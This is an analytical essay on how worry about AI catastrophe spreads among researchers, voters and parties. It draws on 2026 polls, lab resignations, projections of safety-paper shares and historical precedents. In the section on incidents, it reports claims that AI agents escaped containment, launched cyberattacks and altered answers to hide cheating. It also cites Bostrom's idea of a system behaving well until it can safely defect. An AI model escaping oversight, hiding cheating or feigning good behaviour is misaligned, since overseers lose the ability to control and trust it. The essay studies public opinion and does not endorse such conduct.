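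The debate then spread from researchers to executives and politicians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that Altman also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing safety. Trump called talk of AI getting out of control a sick conspiracy. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same forum in Washington.

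Half a dozen national polls on AI appeared within about a month of Coxon's resignation, and most had no earlier reading to compare with. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an Associated Press poll from October in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, though either figure might have been much the same in June.

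Two polls allow a comparison over time. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about the same size, a difference of up to four points could easily be due to chance, and reliably detecting a true three-point rise would take about 4,100 people in each poll. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

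These shifts are small for a month with so much AI news, in which 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news about a slowdown. Neither question mentions extinction, though, so beliefs about that may have shifted more. The headline experiments described earlier raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. As a rough estimate, if the news had the same effect on 69% of the public, the average would rise by about 0.17 points, which might add four to six percentage points to the share who call themselves concerned. An ordinary poll of 1,100 people could miss a change of that size.

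#### What it would take to assign the credit

A sound attribution would start with a panel that answers the same question before and after the events, like the one suggested earlier for researchers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a panel that could serve this purpose. It interviewed 1,320 people about AI in June and July 2026, following a round in February and March, and reports 93% retention. Another round after September could show which people changed their answers.

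Such a panel would also need to record who had heard the warnings. Suppose concern about extinction rises from 45% to 53% among the 69% who followed the news, and from 45% to 49% among the rest. The second group's four-point rise is an estimate of the effect of other events, such as the midterm campaign or rows over data centres. Subtracting it leaves a four-point effect of the news among those who followed it, or about three points across the whole population.

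The calculation works only if opinion in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the news, which is doubtful. People who follow stories about AI may have been growing more worried anyway, and those who don't will have heard about Coxon from friends. Even a reliable result would give only the combined effect of a hacking incident, a resignation, a percentage and the endorsement of several billionaires. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to read about different ones before everyone has read about them all.

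None of these was an academic finding. Hubinger's 10% was a personal judgement, and anyone could understand the July incident without having read Omohundro. The literature contributed indirectly, as the source of the argument Coxon and Hubinger were making.

### Whether the public follows the experts

Surveys show little sign that the public takes its worry about AI from researchers. If it did, the two groups' concern should rise and fall together, perhaps with a delay. Between 2022 and 2023, Pew's measure of public concern rose by fourteen points, while ESPAI respondents' estimates of an extremely bad outcome fell. Over roughly the next year, researchers' estimates of extinction or disempowerment rose a little, while YouGov's measure of public concern fell from 43% to 36%.

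Four rounds of an expert survey are too few to rule out that public concern follows expert opinion with a lag, and public concern did recover in 2025. But AI Impacts didn't publish its 2024 results until September 2026, so the recovery can't have been a response to them. The public could have responded to individual scientists, whose warnings don't reliably reflect what their colleagues think.

In a 2025 Pew report, 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. Bao and colleagues found mixed views among AI scientists, which helps explain how experts can sound cheerful in one poll and alarmed in the next.

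The public and experts are closer together on catastrophe. Rethink Priorities cites its own earlier survey of Americans, in which the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1% and the median was about 15%. That median is not far above the latest ESPAI median of 10%, though question format can change such answers enormously.

Both groups also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Misuse topped researchers' worries in the UCL survey. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. The public might have learned this ordering from experts, but people would also reach it from their own experience, which includes scammers but not rogue AI.

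### Films, jobs and chatbots

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. On the larger danger, he brought up "Terminator", a film in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said people relate to that. He is only one man, but more Americans probably got the idea that AI could threaten humanity from "Terminator" than from Bostrom.

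Popular fear of computers is older than the academic argument about AI risk. Burck's list of such fears appeared a year before Good's paper on the intelligence explosion. Unemployment came first on the list and remains a more common worry than extinction. In Pew's latest survey, 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

In YouGov's spring poll, only 2% said they had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and 74% knew nobody who had. Among workers, 36% worried about their own job or hours, almost the same share as in July 2023. While 46% of respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society, only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. This gap suggests that much of the worry reaches people second-hand, through news, films and conversation, and these channels give academic ideas their best chance of reaching the public.

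People who use AI regularly tend to have a better opinion of it. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26% of all adults. Using the tools may reassure people, or optimists may adopt them sooner. But in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% overall. Some of them may have encountered the arguments for AI risk, and this is almost the only sign in public polls of the pattern Field found among researchers. However, people who call themselves knowledgeable may not have read any research, and their concern could come from alarming podcasts instead.

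I think academic work explains very little of how many people worry about AI, and almost none of the change from year to year. Films and earlier fears made the idea familiar, ChatGPT probably accounts for most of the jump in 2023, and jobs and party politics fit the later shifts among young people and liberals better than any paper does. The literature has had more influence on the form the worry takes, including the percentages, the ten-year horizons and the phrase "human control", and it has also influenced what pollsters ask. About eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though most of them had probably never been asked about it before.

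## What the spread so far implies for future shifts in opinion

Safety's share of papers at the three main machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Extending that rise with a logistic curve gives a share of about 39% or about 14% in 2030, depending on the assumed ceiling. Both versions fit the past data about equally well, and neither predicts how worried people will be.

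### Extending the curve

On a logistic curve with share s and ceiling K, the ratio s/(K − s) grows by the same factor every year. Two observations and an assumed K therefore determine the whole curve.

If K is 100%, the ratio was 0.3/99.7, or 0.0030, in 2019 and 8.3/91.7, or 0.0905, in 2026. It grew about 30-fold in seven years, so the growth rate r is ln(30.1)/7, or 0.486 per year. Four more years at that rate would multiply the ratio by 7.0, to 0.633, and the share in 2030 would be 0.633/1.633, or 39%.

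If the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling (K) of 15%, we can project it from the ratio of the share to its distance from the ceiling. That ratio was 0.3/14.7, or 0.0204, in 2019 and 8.3/6.7, or 1.24, in 2026. It grew about 61-fold in seven years, so the growth rate (r) is 0.587 per year. Four more years at that rate would multiply the ratio by 10.4, to 12.9, and bring the share to 15% × 12.9/13.9, or 14%, in 2030.

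| Year | Actual share | Ceiling 15% | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2027 | | 10.4% | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| 2028 | | 12.0% | 15.6% | 19.3% |
| 2030 | | 13.9% | 22.6% | 38.8% |

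Both curves miss the intermediate years by about half a percentage point on average, so those years don't show which fits better. The 15% curve matches 2024 and 2025 almost exactly but is much too high for 2022 and 2023. The 100% curve is closer in 2022 and 2023 but further off afterwards.

The starting year matters too, because the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers. With a ceiling of 100%, a curve through 2022 and 2026 reaches 45% in 2030, while one through 2024 and 2026 reaches 28%. A ceiling of 100% is absurd, since it would mean that nobody at these conferences worked on anything else. But no calculation produces a ceiling of 15%, because the ceiling depends on what companies hire people to do, what reviewers like and how many ordinary engineering problems researchers choose to call safety, all of which can change.

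Even an accurate forecast of safety's share of papers would predict belief poorly. That share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while the share of ESPAI respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe rose by about 4.5 points between those years' surveys. If safety reached 39% of papers with its present mix of subjects, only about 2.3% of all papers would deal directly with catastrophe (6% of 39%). The other safety papers would mostly cover interpretability, alignment training and similar work.

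### When newcomers are more worried

Opinion in a growing field can shift quickly even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of AI researchers are concerned about catastrophe, however concern is measured, and 60% of each year's newcomers are. If the field grows by 30% a year and 10% of its members leave each year, with the same mix of views as those who stay, the share who are concerned will rise.

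For every 100 researchers this year, there will be 130 next year, of whom 90 are incumbents and 40 are new. In general, if g is the growth rate, d the share who leave and N the concerned share of newcomers, the concerned share x changes each year according to

x(next year) = [(1 − d)x + (g + d)N] / (1 + g)

With these numbers, x rises from 50% to 53.1% after one year, 55.2% after two and 57.7% after four. In a field of constant size with the same rate of departure, x would reach only 53.4% after four years and would take about 14 years to reach 57.7%. A growth rate of 30% is plausible, since the three conferences accepted 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024, although the number of papers can grow faster than the number of people.

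The average can approach the newcomers' 60% but never pass it. Newcomers who are less concerned than existing researchers can lower it just as fast. If the boom attracts people who come for the salaries and only 40% of them are concerned, the average falls to 42.3% in four years, and a journalist might wrongly report that researchers had been reassured.

Nobody has shown that newcomers are more worried. In ESPAI's 2023 round, seniority made little difference. Younger members of the public are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But the students who choose to study machine learning may be the ones who don't share this view.

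### Incidents, quiet years and failed predictions

An accident is the most likely thing to speed up the shift. On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the United Nations Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The council had invited him to brief it on these recent incidents, so events rather than papers prompted the invitation.

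*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey study of how people want governments to regulate AI, compares their views with attitudes to nuclear energy, where preferences about regulation have responded strongly to salient events. The comparison seems apt, but it is an inference from current preferences, and the study did not follow anyone through an AI accident. A real incident came in July, an attack on a company most people had never heard of. Nobody died, and polls on AI's general effects moved by only a few points over the following months.

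A worse incident could have a much larger effect than present polls suggest. In a discussion that The Argument published with its poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care. His colleague Lakshya compared the subject to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right.

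The absence of an incident is harder to interpret. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the chance of catastrophe in the next decade is 10% or practically zero. If the decade passes without catastrophe, she should lower her confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to about 47%, because that outcome had a 90% chance under that estimate and nearly 100% under the other. Newspapers and voters will probably discount the risk faster than that. Public concern about extinction fell by ten points between spring 2023 and late 2024, as the warnings became familiar and nothing terrible happened, even though safety research was growing faster than ever.

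Predictions with dates are riskier for the people who make them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that people may be sharing the world with agents smarter than any human "within the next couple of years". If that hasn't happened by the end of 2028, critics will hold it against him despite the word "may". The failed prediction would be evidence about the speed of progress, but poor evidence about whether people could control such agents once they existed.

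It would be more telling if the agents arrived on time and behaved well for years, which ought to reassure people more than a quiet decade with weaker systems. But anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument that a capable system might behave well only until it could safely stop would be only partly reassured. This is a weakness in the argument as a guide to opinion, because few observations could change its supporters' minds and everyone else has a reason to stop listening.

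### Money on both sides

Commercial incentives can increase the number of safety papers while reducing open worry. A company wants models that follow instructions and resist attack, so it pays for the research. It has less reason to want its staff telling newspapers that the product could kill everyone, especially once it has shareholders. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that anxiety over AI contributed to a fall in stock markets in mid-September. CBS News said in an interview with Bengio that Anthropic's stock market flotation had made many of its employees millionaires. Those employees would lose money if a warning frightened investors, although their wealth also makes it easier for them to resign.

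Political spending on AI is more evenly matched than one might expect. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs (committees that can spend without limit on American elections) focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. Groups that favour faster development and lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this. Their backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups concerned about safety or hostile to the technology companies on populist grounds spent the other $44.4 million.

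The election results are weak evidence of how much voters fear an AI catastrophe. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more cited corruption or the cost of living. Voters also went against the data centre industry in 44 of 45 ballot questions with complete counts. But campaigners had mostly talked about noise, the environment and electricity bills, so people could vote against data centres without having any opinion about superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety draws much the same conclusion, even though it has good reason to claim a victory.

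### Whether the concern is becoming partisan

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but that has reversed. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
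|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 37% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 52% |

Democrats are now more concerned than Republicans, the reverse of 2023, though the last column shows almost no change. Most of the shift came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

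President Trump's attacks on AI warnings can't have caused the swap, because Pew asked its questions in June 2026 and the attacks came in September. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called himself the "Hoax Buster" that month and put fear of AI in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. His earlier enthusiasm for AI could have contributed, and so could trust in whoever is in charge. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats may be worried about AI under this president rather than about AI itself, in which case a change of government could reverse the gap again.

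Those questions concern daily life. The best evidence of opinion on the end of humanity is the YouGov question on which liberals were three points below conservatives in 2023 and 17 points above them in September 2026. The size of the gap varies in other polls. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that in April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

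The gaps of seven and 16 points come from different questions, and the size of a gap also depends on which answers the pollster counts as concern. Politico's September poll, which Blaze Media breaks down by 2024 vote, shows this within a single question. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who called the risk significant puts the left ahead by 43% to 34%, and including those who called it moderate makes that 72% to 61%. The parties disagree more about whether the risk is serious than about whether doom is certain.

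Majorities of both parties still agree on much of what to do about AI. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. The Los Angeles Times reports that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but most people in both parties want the government to keep it under human control. Republican politicians are not united behind the president either. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

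Neither party has a firm lead on AI yet. About half of Americans in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle it, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. The two parties had been roughly level in April. Opinion among Republicans also depends on what they think of Trump, since 80% of those who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, but only 49% of other Republicans did. A politician who copied his position would please MAGA Republicans but gain little from the others.

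Garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, disputes the view of some safety campaigners that polarisation is the main danger to their cause. He argues that when a politician adopts a popular policy, the politician gains support and the policy loses none. His examples are Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the deployment in Minneapolis, after fierce partisan criticism of these unpopular decisions.

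This argument is reasonable about how to pressure a president but less convincing about what voters believe, because conservative Republicans did become less concerned as liberal Democrats became more so. A campaign could win a vote in Congress while half the country came to see its central claim as the other side's position. Opinion may also divide along political lines outside America, though not necessarily in the same direction. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that political orientation in Britain was linked to how people judged the benefits and drawbacks of a range of AI uses.

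### Away from the conferences

The most important evidence about advanced AI increasingly comes from inside companies, but companies have been contributing to a smaller share of academic papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and found that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably.

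In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) measured the share of papers at ten conferences that acknowledge industry funding. It rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be moving to their own publication channels. Their data don't include NeurIPS and stop before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The number of industry-funded papers could also have risen while their share fell, because university output may have grown faster. Still, the decline could matter more than its size implies, because 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers without funding.

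O'Donovan and colleagues warn in the UCL survey that AI research was "becoming rapidly privatised" and that the chance for open dialogue between researchers and the public might soon pass. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected a public release. One interviewee pointed out that internal use would leave outsiders with less information.

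Companies still publish a lot about their models, but in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests the company ran on it, and incident reports, which describe something that went wrong. Both can appear within weeks, while a conference paper takes months, and both can contain facts that no outsider could discover. But the company chooses the tests and writes the account. Meanwhile, ordinary academic papers have become much easier to check. The share of empirical papers that provide both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. So although the public can verify experiments on small models better than ever, it must take the most alarming results about the largest models largely on trust.

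Resignations have become another way for concern about AI risk to spread. Coxon's differed from earlier ones because important colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Benton, who had left Anthropic two weeks earlier and was about to join the testing organisation METR, wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more about his own decision sooner than he had planned. In October, David Robinson left OpenAI and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) called him part of a growing chorus.

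Someone who gives up a very well-paid job probably means what they say, so a resignation is good evidence of sincerity but only modest evidence about the danger. Each visible resignation also makes the next one less strange, as threshold models describe. But three resignations within six weeks may share a cause, so they don't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

In an open letter on 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked more researchers to leave, addressing those he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admits that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He now thinks that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and he rejects the argument that a responsible company must stay ahead of its rivals or of China. He is also recruiting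 for an alternative, his nonprofit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He is open about this interest, and he has plainly chosen the work because he believes in the cause.

If many people followed Bengio's advice and left, average opinion inside the companies would change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried, and 100 of those leave. The worried share of the remaining researchers drops from 30% to 22%. The departures would make news, and public concern might rise for a while. But fewer people would be left inside to notice a dangerous result, insist on reporting it or resign over it later. Bengio concedes that staff have access to information and resources that the public lacks, but he doesn't say how the public would learn what these staff know after they left.

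### Recombinant DNA

Scientists have warned about their own work before. In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of the bacteria in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to discuss rules for resuming them. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

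Concern about recombinant DNA spread from a few laboratories to national rules in five years, mostly through letters and meetings among specialists. The public became involved late. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held noisy hearings in 1976 on whether Harvard could do the research, and Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. By then experiments had begun to suggest that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared, and the National Institutes of Health soon relaxed its rules. Yet in a 1986 survey for Congress, about half of Americans still thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger, although most approved of nearly every specific use they were asked about.

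This precedent fits AI badly, although AI researchers like it best and the Future of Life Institute chose Asilomar for its 2017 meeting because of it. A public agency paid for most of the biology and could make its rules a condition of grants, whereas private companies pay for the largest AI models. Biologists could also test the main fear with a simple experiment, by checking whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. There is no equally simple test of whether a future AI system would escape control. The 1974 letter also came from people who wanted to resume the work within a year or two, which is not what Bengio is asking for.

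### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would put enormous amounts of smoke into the air. A team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the most famous scientist on American television, then modelled the effect and concluded that the smoke could block sunlight and freeze the middle of continents. Sagan described this in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, in October 1983, almost two months before the scientific paper appeared in *Science*. The idea had gone from a specialist journal to millions of homes in about a year and a half.

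Research on nuclear winter seems to have changed public opinion very little, because about nine in ten Americans already agreed in polls of the time that an all-out nuclear war could have no winner. It may have had more effect on leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the models had influenced him, though he had many other reasons to want fewer missiles.

In 1986 other climate scientists published milder estimates of nuclear winter, which journalists called nuclear autumn. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia, but it did not. His warning concerned a different kind of fire, but its failure hurt the reputation of the whole nuclear winter theory. From 2007, researchers using newer models again found severe and long-lasting cooling, but far fewer people heard about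 it. When a prediction with a date visibly fails, people can stop paying attention to the broader warning, even if later research supports it.

The comparison with nuclear winter fails because AI systems often misbehave in minor ways, which gives researchers something to study and keeps the subject in the news, whereas nobody can observe a small nuclear winter. People also use AI for everyday tasks such as writing emails, and this affects what they think of it. The public had no similar experience of nuclear weapons in 1983.

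### Climate change

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet. Continuous measurements of the gas began in 1958, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that doubling its concentration would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Wide public attention came only in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee during a heatwave that warming had begun. Governments set up the IPCC the same year. Even counting from 1979, wide public attention took nine years to arrive, and it depended on hot weather.

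Public worry about global warming has gone up and down since 1989, although the evidence for it has grown steadily stronger. In Gallup's polls, a little over 60% of Americans worried a great deal or a fair amount in 1989, about half did in 2011, and about two thirds did in 2017. Economic slumps and party politics explain more of these changes than any paper does.

In the late 1990s, just under half of Republicans and just under half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans did. Pew found a seven-point gap between the parties on AI in June 2026, so if AI follows the same course, most of the partisan divide has yet to form. It could form faster than it did on warming, since the president has already told his supporters that AI doom and global warming are the same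 sort of hoax.

But AI researchers agree far less about the danger than climate scientists do about warming. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly called for a slowdown. Groups that want tighter AI rules also outspent their opponents in the midterms. Voters on the right may find it harder to dismiss a warning from Elon Musk than one from a panel of professors. But warnings from billionaires who keep building the technology they warn about have a credibility problem that Hansen's never had.

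### What to watch

Neither the three precedents nor the fitted curve gives a timetable. The most useful indicators are those that would differ depending on which explanation is right. A change in the citation network's modularity would not be one of them, because it would fit too many explanations. The paper count will become informative in 2028, when the curves with ceilings of 15% and 100% are more than seven points apart, compared with less than three in 2027.

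| Indicator | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of papers at the three conferences in 2028 | About 12%: growth is levelling off near 15%. | About 19%: no ceiling is in sight. Neither result shows what researchers believe. |
| Share of safety papers directly about catastrophe, 6% so far | It rises: researchers are taking up the original argument. | It stays flat: growth comes mostly from work that companies would want anyway. |
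| Answers from the same researchers in two ESPAI rounds | More people raise their estimates than lower them: researchers are changing their minds. | Individuals stay put while the average rises: newcomers or a different mix of respondents explain it. |
| Concern among moderates in Pew's next surveys | Moderates in both parties stay where they are: the sorting is confined to the two ends. | Moderates divide by party too: AI is following climate change. |
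| Share of voters who name AI as a top issue six months after a serious incident | Still higher than before: the incident has raised salience lastingly. | Back where it was: attention has faded, whatever people say when a pollster asks about extinction. |
| Who investigates the next incident | Outsiders with full access publish their evidence: company news is becoming as checkable as academic work. | Only the company reports: the public depends on an interested party and on whoever resigns. |
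| Very capable agents in wide use by 2028, as Benton expects | They arrive and cause serious harm: concern should rise among sceptics who were waiting for evidence. | They arrive and behave well for years: concern should fall. If they don't arrive, forecasts of speed lose credibility, but the question of control stays open. |
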